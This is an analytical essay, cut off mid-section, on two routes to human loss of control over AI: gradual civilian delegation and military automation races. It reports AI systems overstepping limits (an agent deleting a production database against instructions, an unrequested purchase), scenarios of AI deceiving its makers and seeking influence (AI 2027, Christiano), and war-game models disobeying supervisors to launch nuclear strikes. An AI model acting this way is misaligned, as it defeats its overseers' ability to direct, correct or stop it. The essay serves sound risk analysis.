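# Civilian or military? What AI deployment from 2024 to 2026 shows about how humans could lose control of AI

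## Loss of control and the two routes to it

Loss of control of artificial intelligence (AI) means that humans can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop AI systems that matter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al., 2026), an expert survey of the risks of general-purpose AI, traces the worry to the early days of computing and to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener. It says some experts now consider loss of control implausible, while others think it could end in human extinction. People who take the risk seriously also disagree about how it would happen. On one account, companies, public services and individuals hand AI so many ordinary decisions that nobody can take them back. On the other, rival states give AI military roles faster than they can make it reliable.

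Suppose a grocery wholesaler hands its ordering, pricing and delivery planning to AI agents, which are AI systems that can use tools to take actions such as placing orders or sending messages. The agents do the work well and cheaply. Over five years, the human planners leave, the company drops its old software, and its suppliers adopt their own agents, which deal only with the wholesaler's agents. Then the wholesaler's agents start to misjudge demand. The managers notice and have full legal authority to switch the agents off, but they keep them running because nobody left at the company can plan a week's deliveries for four hundred shops.

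In the military case, an air-defence force guards a city against missiles. An officer must approve each shot and has about a minute to do it. A neighbouring state then buys missiles that can reach the city in twenty seconds, dozens at once. Human approval is now too slow to save the city, so the commander lets the software fire by itself. One night the software mistakes an aircraft for a missile and shoots it down. The neighbour's automated batteries return fire, and several exchanges pass before commanders on either side know what started them.

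Neither the civilian nor the military route to loss of control requires an AI system to rebel. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) describes a "passive" form of loss of control, in which people delegate important decisions out of competitive pressure or trust until nobody can oversee them, and an "active" form, in which AI systems work against human oversight. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) has a category of accidental loss of control that would cover both routes. It includes societies that depend on AI for so long that they lose the skills to do without it, and systems that interact too fast for humans to step in. Either route could still end in the active form, since an AI system that resisted correction could do more damage where humans had already given it authority.

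Most of the experimental evidence concerns only the active form. Uuk and colleagues rated 19 studies of properties such as deception and self-preservation and judged loss of control "weakly plausible", a grade for the quality and direction of the evidence rather than a probability. They excluded passive and delegated routes, so their rating does not show how far humans have already handed decisions over to AI. Both accounts considered here start with that question.

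### Degrees of loss of control

Definitions of loss of control vary widely. The loosest, in *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect such incidents from public information, includes a chatbot getting around a guardrail. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* limits the term to cases in which regaining control is "extremely costly or impossible".

In November 2025, Apollo Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI models, proposed a scale for loss of control. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) ranks cases by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). The researchers read 130 works, found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, and kept the 12 with enough detail to estimate the economic damage.

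| Degree | What it covers | Economic damage | Scenarios (of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, easy to contain | Below about $1.4 billion | 0 |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage, difficult but possible to contain | Between the two limits | 8 |
| Strict loss of control | Maximal and permanent harm, such as human extinction | About $550 trillion | 4 |

The lower limit comes from the US Department of Homeland Security, which in 2011 counted a cyberattack on data as a national event once losses reached $1 billion. Stix and colleagues adjusted the figure for inflation.

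Deviations already happen. Stix and colleagues cite a coding system that wiped a company's production database against explicit instructions. They also cite OpenAI's agent Operator, which made a purchase when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. They do not count such events as loss of control, but they say some may be early warnings of it. The dispute between the civilian and military accounts is about the Bounded and Strict degrees.

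The scale fits the air-defence story better than the wholesaler's. Stix and colleagues' examples of Bounded loss of control include an AI system that escalates a conflict into mutual bombing. The wholesaler's trouble does little damage by national standards but is very hard to undo. Their graph can't show that combination, because they used the same damage estimate for severity and persistence. They also excluded human disempowerment because they considered it too uncertain. Counting their scenarios by setting is therefore a poor way to judge which route is more likely.

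One wholesaler losing control of its own operations is not a catastrophe, because other wholesalers can still feed the town. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and notes that people can lose it at one level while keeping it at a higher one. The civilian account describes Bounded loss of control only if much of an economy has the same dependence at once.

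### The two pathways

In the *civilian-delegation pathway*, offices, banks, hospitals and public agencies hand over work to AI under commercial pressure. An organisation that lets AI act without waiting for a person saves time and money, and its competitors follow or lose business. Few decisions to delegate look dangerous at the time. The point of no return comes when withdrawing the AI would do more harm than society will bear, because too many organisations have lost the people, skills and procedures that could replace it.

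The *arms-race pathway* involves armed forces, intelligence services and the companies that supply them. It is driven by fear of defeat, because a state expects to lose if it requires human approval for each step and its rival does not. The state therefore deploys AI that it has not yet made reliable. It passes the point of no return when it can no longer put humans back in charge without exposing itself to attack or, in a crisis, when automated forces on both sides act faster than leaders can call them off.

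The military route to loss of control can be gradual as well as sudden, so speed doesn't cleanly separate it from the civilian one. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which applies safety-engineering methods, distinguishes a quick, overt takeover from an accumulation of threats that ends at a trigger point. The air-defence case has elements of both, with years of procurement followed by a few minutes of firing. Stix and colleagues warn that loss of control can happen so gradually that people find it hard to say when it occurs, especially in advance. That is a reason to monitor the conditions that build up beforehand instead of waiting for the moment itself.

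### AI agents

Those conditions were hard to observe while most people used AI through chatbots. A chatbot produces text and a person decides what to do with it, but a person who follows its advice often leaves little trace. Agents take actions themselves. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which draws on usage records of the company's Claude models, counts any AI system as an agent if it has tools that let it take actions, like running code, calling other software or messaging other agents. Each use of a tool can leave a record. Researchers can use these records to estimate how often a person was involved, how long an agent ran before it stopped, and whether anyone could undo what it did.

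The spread of these products is recent. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, examined 30 prominent agents, each able to make at least three tool calls on its own and to change things on a computer. Developers had released 24 of the 30, or given them major agent features, in 2024 and 2025. How independently they worked depended on the type:

- Chat assistants typically carried out one set of actions and waited for the next prompt.
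- Browser agents, which click and type on web pages, tended to run to the end of a task with little chance for the user to step in.
- Business agents needed a person to set them up, but afterwards an incoming email or a change in a database could often start them with nobody present.

Four of the 30 acted autonomously without any documented way for the user to stop them.

There is now some data on how humans might lose control of AI, but it is incomplete. Anthropic's records cover only one supplier, and the company used Claude to classify them and cannot see whether customers check the results later. Armed forces seldom publish comparable records. Civilian delegation will therefore be better documented than military delegation, and a longer list of civilian examples is not in itself evidence that the civilian route is more dangerous.

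### Adoption, granted autonomy, stakes and reversibility

News about the spread of AI often conflates four quantities. *Adoption* is how many people or organisations use AI, whatever they let it do. *Granted autonomy* is how much an AI system is allowed to do before a human approves or checks its actions. The *stakes* are the harm that wrong decisions would cause. *Reversibility* is whether people can take authority back from AI without unacceptable losses.

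People choose how much autonomy to grant an AI agent, however capable its model is. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels of autonomy by the user's role. From lowest to highest, the user is an *operator*, who directs the work and calls on the agent for help; a *collaborator*, who shares planning and execution with the agent; a *consultant*, who gives feedback while the agent leads; an *approver*; or an *observer*. The paper describes how a developer could build an agent to work at any of these levels with the same model and tools. A simple agent that runs all day in the background has more autonomy than a very capable one that must ask before every step.

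The stakes vary just as widely within one setting. Stix and colleagues compare an AI system that transliterates archive documents for an army with one in an active targeting system. A count of military AI projects would include both, but only the targeting system could kill people if it failed.

Reversibility is the easiest of the four to misread, because the word also applies to single actions. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls, Anthropic estimated that 73 per cent had a human in the loop in some way and only 0.8 per cent were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. These figures are reassuring about individual actions, but they do not measure dependence. The wholesaler could cancel any order its agents placed and still be unable to run without them.

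Adoption can rise while granted autonomy falls, and Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, is an example. Its user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026. Its longest uninterrupted runs had grown from under 25 minutes to over 45 during the autumn, but they became somewhat shorter from mid-January. Anthropic concedes that run length is an imperfect measure of autonomy and suspects that the mix of users and tasks had changed, which would be enough to lower the average. Newer users let Claude Code act without step-by-step approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40 per cent. If a hundred experienced users at 40 per cent are joined by a hundred new users at 20 per cent, all equally active, the average drops to 30 per cent although nobody has become more cautious, and the total number of unsupervised sessions rises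 by half.

Organisations also reduce autonomy on purpose. In Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026), banking and industry sources describe banks tightening controls on their own agents. This lowers granted autonomy whether or not those banks are using more agents. It is also a modest sign of reversibility, since the banks could still take some authority back.

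Adoption is usually the easiest of the four to count and the least informative about loss of control. Both pathways require humans to give AI a great deal of autonomy over decisions whose stakes are high, at least when added together, and then be unable to withdraw that autonomy.

### Where safeguards would go

Where safeguards are most urgent depends on which route is more likely. If it is the civilian route, the work belongs mainly in commercial law and business practice. Regulators could require companies that run essential services to keep staff who can work without AI, and could make firms liable for what their agents do. They could also ask for better stop controls, because Staufer and colleagues found that some business platforms let customers stop all their agents at once but not individual ones. If the military route is more likely, the work belongs in military policy and arms control,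 including rules about which weapons may fire without approval, reliability tests before deployment, and agreements between rivals.

Much of the existing law on loss of control concerns the developers of AI models. California's Senate Bill 53, for instance, includes loss of control among the critical safety incidents that frontier AI developers (the makers of the most capable general models) must identify and report. In the two invented cases, however, a wholesaler's management and an air-defence commander made the decisive choices, rather than a developer.

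The same remedy can also be much harder to apply in a military setting than in a civilian one. For accidental loss of control, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit-breakers, automatic cut-outs like those that halt trading on a falling stock market. A regulator could require every large wholesaler to install one and practise using it. But if a defence ministry installed one in its air defences, an enemy might attack while the circuit-breaker was tripped.

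## The case for loss of control through the civilian economy

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest version of the civilian account. It argues that people could permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and the state even if AI improved only in small steps and no AI system ever tried to seize power.

Kulveit and colleagues think institutions serve people partly because people deliberately influence them, by voting, striking, boycotting companies and choosing what to buy, but mostly because institutions need people. A company that needs workers has to pay them, and workers spend their wages on things they want, so other companies make those things. In the United States, about 60 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP) has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for around 70 per cent. Governments need taxpayers,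 officials and soldiers, which has given even autocrats a reason to fund schools. Culture also depends on people, so a custom that ruined its followers usually died out with them.

AI that does the same work better or more cheaply removes the need for people to do it. A government that draws most of its revenue from AI companies loses little money if its citizens are poor or badly educated. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to a *rentier state*, which gets its revenue from a resource such as oil and so depends less on its taxpayers. Automating the security forces would also remove a check on the government, because police officers can refuse to fire on a crowd.

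Each loss makes the others worse. A company that grows rich by replacing its staff can spend the money lobbying against limits on AI and making the change look attractive. Remedies can shift the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI profits and pays every citizen an income, people can buy things again, but they depend on a government that no longer needs their taxes.

Rich societies already support millions of people who do no paid work, which suggests that usefulness isn't the only thing protecting them. A reader made this objection in the comments on *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit's follow-up post of February 2025, and another replied that people who have jobs care about relatives who don't. That protection would weaken if hardly anyone had a job to bargain with, but citizens could still vote. Kulveit and colleagues therefore also have to show that elections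 would come to change little. They suggest this would happen as politicians relied on AI to choose, draft and interpret laws, which is one of the more speculative steps in their argument.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

In *relative disempowerment*, people stay well off, or even get richer, while their share of influence shrinks. Suppose households buy 70 of an economy's output of 100. If output grows tenfold and household spending only doubles, households buy 140 out of 1,000, and their share falls from 70 per cent to 14 per cent. They can buy twice as much as before, but companies now make most of their sales to other buyers. Kulveit and colleagues see a parallel in the Indigenous cultures of North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before but little influence in the countries around them.

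In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy looks wealthy. AI-run businesses might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or suppliers might stop making goods for human customers because other buyers pay more.

People could easily miss the relative kind of loss of control, because growth, profits and public services might all improve while it happened. Rising wages would also be poor evidence against it, because in a simplified model from Kulveit and colleagues, wages climb during the early stages of automation and then collapse before automation is complete.

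Loss of control can happen before absolute disempowerment. If people can no longer redirect the AI systems that run their economy, they have lost control of those systems, even if they live comfortably.

### Two earlier versions

The civilian account predates today's AI agents. In *What failure looks like*, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019) described a slow catastrophe that begins with measurement. He argued that machine learning is best at goals that people can measure easily. A police force might ask an AI system to bring down reported crime. That figure falls if there are fewer crimes, but also if victims stop reporting them, and a search by trial and error will settle on whatever lowers it. For a while, people can spot the problem and choose a better measure. As the system grows more complex, they need AI to do this too, and their intentions have less and less effect on the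 result.

In the second part of Christiano's essay, training produces AI systems that seek influence. They behave well while good behaviour earns them more authority. Then a war or a serious cyberattack sets off a chain of automation failures from which society cannot recover. This scenario requires AI that works against people, whereas the one about measurement requires only ordinary delegation. Christiano did not present either as the most likely future. In the discussion under *What failure looks like*, he wrote that his median expectation was for people to solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

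Two years later Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, added a mechanism that does not depend on any particular company. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021), he imagined software that could do most of a manager's job. In his scenario, companies that adopt it close deals faster, and the rest fall behind. Automated firms in materials, construction, property and utilities begin to trade mainly with one another, forming what he called a "production web". They sell plenty of cheap goods, so people have little to complain about. By the time people conclude that the firms are working against their long-term interests, they depend on those firms to survive. Eventually the firms use up farmland and drinking water, and humanity dies out.

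Critch told the story several times with different details. In one version companies automate managers before engineers, and in another they start with the engineers. Banks either drop out of the web or automate to keep up. The ending stays the same because competition rewards whoever automates further. Shutting down one firm, or perfecting its software, would leave an opening for another.

### The argument in five premises

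The three works differ in emphasis, but together they support an argument with five premises:

1. Delegating decisions to AI pays.
2. Organisations that refuse to delegate lose ground to those that do.
3. Human oversight thins as the volume of AI decisions grows.
4. Dependence on AI makes withdrawing it too costly.
5. Nobody is in a position to stop the process as a whole.

If all five hold for important decisions across an economy, people end up unable to correct or stop the AI systems that matter, although nobody chose that outcome. The argument fails if any one of them is false at that scale.

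### Profit and competition

There are good reasons to expect companies to profit from delegating work to AI. A human expert takes years to train, while a company can copy an AI system for the cost of the computing and run it all night. Kulveit and colleagues add that human labour comes with minimum wages, safety rules and payroll taxes, and that AI has few equivalent costs.

AI also makes expensive mistakes, and a sensible company will not delegate work that AI does badly. This slows delegation more than it prevents it, because a company can wait until AI is reliable at a task before delegating it. Once AI is reliable, people become comfortable letting their own skills decline.

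Delegating decisions to AI may also be less visible than replacing a person with a machine. *Who's in Charge* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, argues that human workers will first have to compete with teams of humans and AI. Suppose a loan officer with an AI assistant handles three times as many applications as one without, and accepts nearly all the assistant's suggestions. The bank still has a human loan officer, but the assistant in effect decides who gets a loan.

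The claim that organisations fall behind competitors if they refuse to adopt AI is harder to establish. A small-town hospital may have no competitor, some customers will pay for human service, and licensing laws protect many professions. *Why do we need social singularity* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that AI will spread in much the same way everywhere. The European Union has a long tradition of protecting workers, China's ruling party can restrict deployment directly, and the United States relies more on voluntary measures.

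Kulveit and colleagues reply that a country which gives up the benefits of AI may fall behind economically, leaving the most power to the countries whose people have the least say. They also count military and diplomatic rivalry among the reasons governments automate, which is why some people treat the civilian and military pathways as one. The size of the economic disadvantage matters, because many companies and countries will accept a requirement for human approval if it costs a company 1 per cent of its revenue, but few will if it costs 30 per cent. Kulveit and colleagues expect the disadvantage to be significant but do not estimate its size.

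### Oversight

Oversight is difficult partly because AI can make more decisions than people can check. Suppose an insurer has ten reviewers who can each check 50 claims a day properly. If its AI settles 1,000 claims a day, they can check half. If it settles 20,000, they can check 2.5 per cent. Checking every claim would take another 390 reviewers, which would cancel much of the saving from using AI.

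High volume alone doesn't defeat oversight, however, because reviewers can check samples, as factories and auditors have long done. Samples work well for common faults. If 1 per cent of the insurer's 20,000 claims were wrong, the reviewers would see about five bad ones a day. But a fault that affected one claim in 100,000 would turn up in their sample only about once every 200 days, after about forty customers had suffered from it. The reviewers could also miss a fault that did not show in the file, which is Christiano's point about measurement.

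Control also requires more than detecting errors. Chin and colleagues describe a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and say that whoever is in control also needs enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way. The insurer's reviewers might find the fault but be unable to correct it before the AI settles another 20,000 claims.

The obvious remedy is to use AI systems to check other AI systems. Christiano worries that the checkers could develop the same faults as the systems they check, leaving people reliant on two systems they do not understand. That seems too pessimistic as a general rule, since an imperfect checker can still be useful. But people keep control only if they can find out when the checker is wrong.

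### Dependence

Technologies often become hard to replace for reasons that have little to do with their quality. Jedlička, although a critic of gradual scenarios, explains that this *lock-in* happens because organisations have already spent the money, built their routines around the technology and coordinated with others who use it. Kulveit and colleagues add that people stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over. If students think AI will soon do all translation, they train for something else, and a few years later there are too few translators to manage without AI.

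Lock-in is not always permanent. Jedlička gives the example of railways in the United States, which had more than twenty incompatible track widths before the Civil War. One of these widths became the standard despite the expense of changing track, but it took the Union's victory to speed the change.

Large-scale delegation to AI would also give some people and AI systems a reason to keep it in place. In a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast about AI risk, Christiano imagined a society that had delegated its work to 100 billion AI "employees". In that society, almost everyone doing anything would oppose a return to human work and would be powerful enough to prevent it. Jedlička also expects opposition from human workers, suppliers and investors whose income depends on AI.

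Dependence on AI is not the same as loss of control. Modern cities depend on electricity, but people still control it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) similarly argues that people who delegate may keep the right to decide, a workable replacement, and institutions that can change the arrangement. Under its definition, permanent disempowerment requires the loss of every realistic way to regain control.

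Defenders of the civilian account should accept this. They reply that AI, unlike electricity, would make decisions, such as who gets a loan or which patient a surgeon sees first. Dependence becomes loss of control when people rely on such decisions and can't correct them. Chin and colleagues point out that people may lose control without any AI gaining it, because disruption is enough. The wholesaler described earlier was in that position.

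A practical test is whether an organisation could do the work for a month without AI. Being able to change suppliers is a weaker safeguard, because a hospital that can replace one company's scheduling system with another's has some control over each company but still cannot schedule operations without AI.

### Who could stop it

Competition could weaken owners' oversight of AI managers. A board can dismiss an AI manager as it would a human one, and if the AI does what its owners want, the profits still go to people. But suppose the board meets its AI manager every week and finds that competitors without such meetings move faster, so it tells the AI to proceed without the meetings. The AI obeys and profits rise, but the board no longer knows what it has agreed to. Every board might prefer a slower pace for the whole industry, but a board that slowed down alone would fall behind its competitors.

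Wealth doesn't guarantee lasting power either. Kulveit and colleagues cite an argument about the English landed aristocracy, which was rich at the start of the industrial revolution but still lost power to entrepreneurs. Owners would still quickly notice an AI manager that lost them money, which makes them a good check on mistakes that hurt shareholders, but a poor one on harm to everyone else.

Courts can help if those other people can show who harmed them and how. That is difficult in Critch's story, because courts applying American competition law mainly consider whether consumers are worse off, and the automated firms sell good products cheaply. Chin (2025) notes in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* that when many AI systems interact, it may be impossible to trace the harm to one of them. Legislators could make companies liable for what their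 AI does, even if no one can prove fault.

Kulveit and colleagues want regulators to require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict AI ownership of assets and tax AI revenue. They expect such rules to be mostly stopgaps, because the more a rule costs, the more companies gain by evading it. Their example of corporate influence is the tobacco industry, which shaped policy and public attitudes for decades. The industry delayed regulation for a long time, but governments eventually restricted smoking. A similar delay in regulating AI would lead to loss of control through the civilian economy only if dependence on AI became irreversible first.

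Experts may also fail to act because each expects the solution to come from another field. Kulveit calls this a "shell game" in a follow-up. An economist worried about wages might assume that the government will redistribute money, while a political scientist worried about the government might assume that voters will restrain it.

The public could intervene too. Jedlička mainly objects that gradual scenarios include feedback that makes things worse but leave out feedback that would slow them down. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm workers broke threshing machines in the 1830s, and the Writers Guild of America contested the use of AI in 2023. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may organise more effectively than the machine-breakers did. Jedlička admits that the effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, but he thinks serious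 conflict over AI is more likely than a quiet slide into disempowerment.

Kulveit and colleagues answer that a state with advanced AI could predict and suppress unrest. This assumes that people have already lost much of their influence over the state, which is what the argument is supposed to show. It cannot explain why people would fail to resist earlier.

Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, doubts that a long period of partial control is possible. In the discussion under Christiano's essay, he argued that people with fairly reliable AI would immediately use it to build better AI and undo earlier damage, and that if they had lost the power to do that, they would soon lose nearly everything. Christiano agreed that this period could be brief, perhaps around a year, but thought it was people's last chance to change the outcome.

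Together, the replies make a good case that no single company can stop the process by holding back. They make a much weaker case that governments can't stop it, since a government can bind every company in a market at once. The civilian account is therefore strongest where delegation crosses borders or happens faster than legislation.

### Expected observations by 2026

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes and how much money AI spends without supervision. Few organisations publish these figures, but if their account is right, there should be three changes that outsiders can look for.

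| Expected by 2026 | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Granted autonomy rises: organisations let AI do more before a human approves or checks it, even when the task and the user's experience stay the same | Adoption grows and models improve, but organisations keep their approval rules or tighten them |
| Delegation spreads from low-stakes work, such as drafting emails, to high-stakes work, such as approving loans or changing prescriptions | AI in high-stakes work only advises, and the people responsible regularly overrule it |
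| Reversals are few: after a failure, organisations repair the AI and carry on, or withdraw its authority only briefly | Organisations often take authority back, keep it, and manage without serious loss |

Loss of control through the civilian economy could take much longer than two years, so a failed prediction about 2024 to 2026 would mainly be evidence against the claim that the process is already well under way.

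Rising autonomy and stakes would also be ambiguous evidence, because both would rise if AI were simply useful and people could still take back the work they had delegated. Reversals are more informative, but only where an organisation had a reason to attempt one. The most informative cases are those in which AI caused serious harm and its users tried to return to human decisions. If they usually succeeded, that would count against the claim about dependence, however much work they had delegated.

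## The case for loss of control through military competition

Some people expect humans to lose control of AI through military competition, mainly because no authority can set rules for rival governments the way a government can for every company in its market. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) points out that armed forces have no equivalent of the financial regulators who impose circuit-breakers on trading, so states would have to agree on any halt among themselves.

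The fullest early version of this account is the military chapter of *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023). In its story, officers first ask AI for battle plans, which turn out better than their own. Then a new weapon leaves too little time to answer a surprise attack, so leaders let AI retaliate by itself. The leaders would prefer every country to automate less, but they don't trust their rivals to do so. Eventually a system mistakenly detects an attack and retaliates. The other side's systems respond, and the war is over before anyone works out how it started. The paper calls this a "flash war", after the Flash Crash of 2010, when trading algorithms helped wipe about a trillion dollars off share values in minutes. A flash war would do lasting damage, unlike the crash, from which share prices soon recovered.

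Leaders might accept this danger knowingly. Hendrycks and his co-authors imagine generals who see a 10 per cent chance of losing control of automated forces and a 99 per cent chance of losing a war without them. If automation removed the risk of defeat, it would be the better choice for anyone who thought losing control was less than about ten times as bad as losing the war. The rival can make the same calculation, and once both sides have automated, neither has an advantage. If each side's 10 per cent risk is independent of the other's, there is a 19 per cent chance that at least one side loses control.

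Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, made a more modest claim five years earlier. In *Technology Roulette* (2018), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, he predicted that the US security establishment would lose control of its creations "on a number of occasions and in a number of ways". He argued that deterrence discourages attacks but doesn't prevent accidents. He was describing accidents that better planning could make rarer and less harmful, not a permanent loss of control.

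This argument does not require an arms race in the usual sense. Scholars commonly reserve that term for rivals whose military spending or forces grow abnormally fast. Scharre used Michael Wallace's threshold of 10 per cent growth in spending a year and found nothing like it in AI, which made up about 0.7 per cent of the US defence budget in 2020. He still feared an "arms race in speed", in which each side automates to keep up with the other.

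### Fear of China in *AI 2027*

The best-known scenario of this kind is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. OpenBrain's AI models, named Agent-1 to Agent-5, gradually take over its research. The story has two endings, and in the "race" ending AI takes over the world in 2030. Fear of China affects four decisions along the way.

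| Date in the story | Decision | Part played by China |
|---|---|---|
| August 2027 | The White House presses on with more capable AI, and Chinese approaches about arms control lead nowhere | Officials expect a catastrophic defeat by China if they stop |
| October 2027 | A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, despite signs that it is working against its makers | DeepCent is two months behind |
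| November 2027 | OpenBrain gives Agent-5 more autonomy, including in defence research, and the president rejects a treaty to pause | The committee sees its chance to beat China |
| 2028 | US commanders take humans out of the loop, and AI plans industrial zones that build weapons and robots | Agent-5 convinces them that China is building terrifying new weapons |

In this story, humans lose control before the commanders step aside. Kokotajlo and colleagues say December 2027 was probably the last month in which people had any plausible chance of controlling their future. The most important decision is the October vote about an AI system doing research inside a company. *AI 2027* therefore supports the military account on motive better than on where control is lost. The scenario also depends on AI deliberately deceiving people, which the flash war does not.

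Competition with China is one of several motives for not slowing down. According to a short summary of *AI 2027*, the company and defence officials who make the decision would also lose a lot of power by slowing down. In a later scenario, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), OpenBrain has two American competitors only a month behind it. A company in that position could refuse to pause because of its American competitors alone.

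Kokotajlo and colleagues present their story as one of many possible futures. It shows how fear of losing could lead to loss of control, but it is not evidence that this will happen.

### The premises of the military case

Without AI that schemes against people, the military case rests on five premises:

1. Speed decides battles.
2. Human approval costs speed.
3. Neither side can verify the other's restraint.
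4. Secrecy hides faults in military AI.
5. The systems involved can kill people or escalate a conflict.

Military AI can act faster without human approval, which gives states a reason to remove it. Rivals can't safely agree to keep human approval if they can't check on each other. Hidden faults also lead states to trust systems they shouldn't, and a failure can then start or widen a war.

### Speed and human approval

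Machines already defend ships, bases and vehicles against rockets and missiles at close range faster than people could. Scharre worries that machines will outpace people in more kinds of combat. He quotes Robert Work, then US deputy defence secretary, who asked how the United States would respond if a rival's machines made faster decisions, even bad ones. If the United States automates too, both sides become faster without becoming safer. Some Chinese scholars have written of a battlefield "singularity", when combat becomes too fast for humans to make the decisions.

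Much of war is slower than the air-defence example, where waiting a minute for approval was fatal because the missile arrived in twenty seconds. A minute's delay would hardly matter in a strike on a bridge that planners had chosen the day before. Scharre also thought that people and machines together made better decisions than machines alone, so a force that cut people out would make faster but worse decisions. He based that judgement on the AI of 2021, and it becomes less certain as AI improves.

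But human approval has other drawbacks. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, notes that a person can control only one drone at a time and may refuse an unethical order. An enemy can also jam the radio link, which makes a drone that needs approval useless. Armies therefore have an incentive to build weapons that keep fighting when cut off from their operators, even where speed doesn't matter.

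Human approval can also stop being a real check even while an army's rules still require it. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of public attitudes in nine countries, warns that time pressure may make human oversight of military AI "more formal than meaningful". Danzig went further and saw "little and declining benefit" in keeping humans in the loop.

Human review can catch a machine's error. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) retells the story of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when the early-warning system reported five American missiles. Procedure required him to pass on the warning, but he distrusted the system and correctly declared a false alarm. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the warning. Petrov had time to think and was willing to doubt the computer, but an operator who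 must confirm a target every few seconds doesn't have that time.

### Verification

Arms control has worked best where inspectors can measure something. Fujimoto and Benz give the example of two Russian missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25. A treaty banned only the SS-20, but the two looked identical from the outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. No comparable test exists for AI. A drone that waits for approval and one that doesn't may differ only in a software setting, which the owner could change after the inspectors left.

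Checking how a model will behave is harder still. According to Fujimoto and Benz, nobody can currently verify that an advanced AI model won't make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. They compare the problem to the Biological Weapons Convention, which still has no formal verification after decades of negotiation, partly because so much biological research has peaceful uses. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) also describes traditional arms control as a poor fit for highly capable AI. One alternative it proposes is an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses.

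Fujimoto and Benz suggest monitoring the computing power that armed forces use, which might mean inspectors don't need to look inside the models. The suggestion relies on the hypothesis that military systems that use more computing power are more dangerous, and they propose research to test it.

Verification also matters less where a state has its own reasons for restraint. A government that fears an accidental nuclear war should want people to control its nuclear weapons whatever its rival does, and several governments have given assurances of human control. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that every nuclear power would keep to such a limit. They point to the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating launch decisions and think automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground.

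Rendall and colleagues also write that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. Chin and colleagues suspect that the companies selling military AI may have exaggerated the threats used to justify it. The military account could be right even so, because a state that wrongly believes it is in a race will still hurry. But a mistaken belief should be easier to correct than a real race, if each side is willing to reveal some of what it is doing.

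### Secrecy, accidents and escalation

A fault in military AI can stay hidden much longer than one in commercial AI. If a company's AI overcharges customers, they will soon complain, but armed forces classify their results and may not use a system against a capable enemy until war begins. In the scenario *AI 2027*, so few people know about Agent-4 that the public learns of the warning signs only through a leak.

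Secrecy hides faults from outsiders more than from commanders, though, and haste may be the greater danger. Scharre describes the development of the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft with tilting rotors. Short of time, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a hazardous airflow around the rotors. The same airflow later caused a crash that killed 19 people. These figures are public because the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, investigated. The programme's manager blamed a funding deadline, so armed forces evidently can skip safety tests even without pressure from a foreign rival.

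Secrecy could do more harm after an accident. Fujimoto and Benz cite the security researcher Chris Meserole, who argues that a state would struggle to calm a crisis if its rival mistook an AI failure for an attack. Governments usually settle such misunderstandings by presenting evidence, which is difficult when nobody can explain why the AI failed or promise that it won't fail again.

A failure can be lethal without being a loss of control. If a faulty drone fires on its own side, for example, commanders can ground the fleet. Military competition would lead to a loss of control only if leaders could not stop a failure in time or did not dare to withdraw a system.

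Some evidence on escalation comes from simulations in which AI models played national decision-makers. Fujimoto and Benz cite a 2024 study in which all five models tested tended to escalate, and most took violent or nuclear action in rare cases. In a 2025 study of twelve newer models, some disobeyed their supervisor's commands and launched nuclear strikes. Newer models have since replaced all those tested, and a model in a role-playing exercise may behave differently from one connected to real weapons. The studies are a good reason to test models before giving them such roles, but they provide little evidence about armed forces in which officers still make the decisions.

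### Reliable weapons and slow procurement

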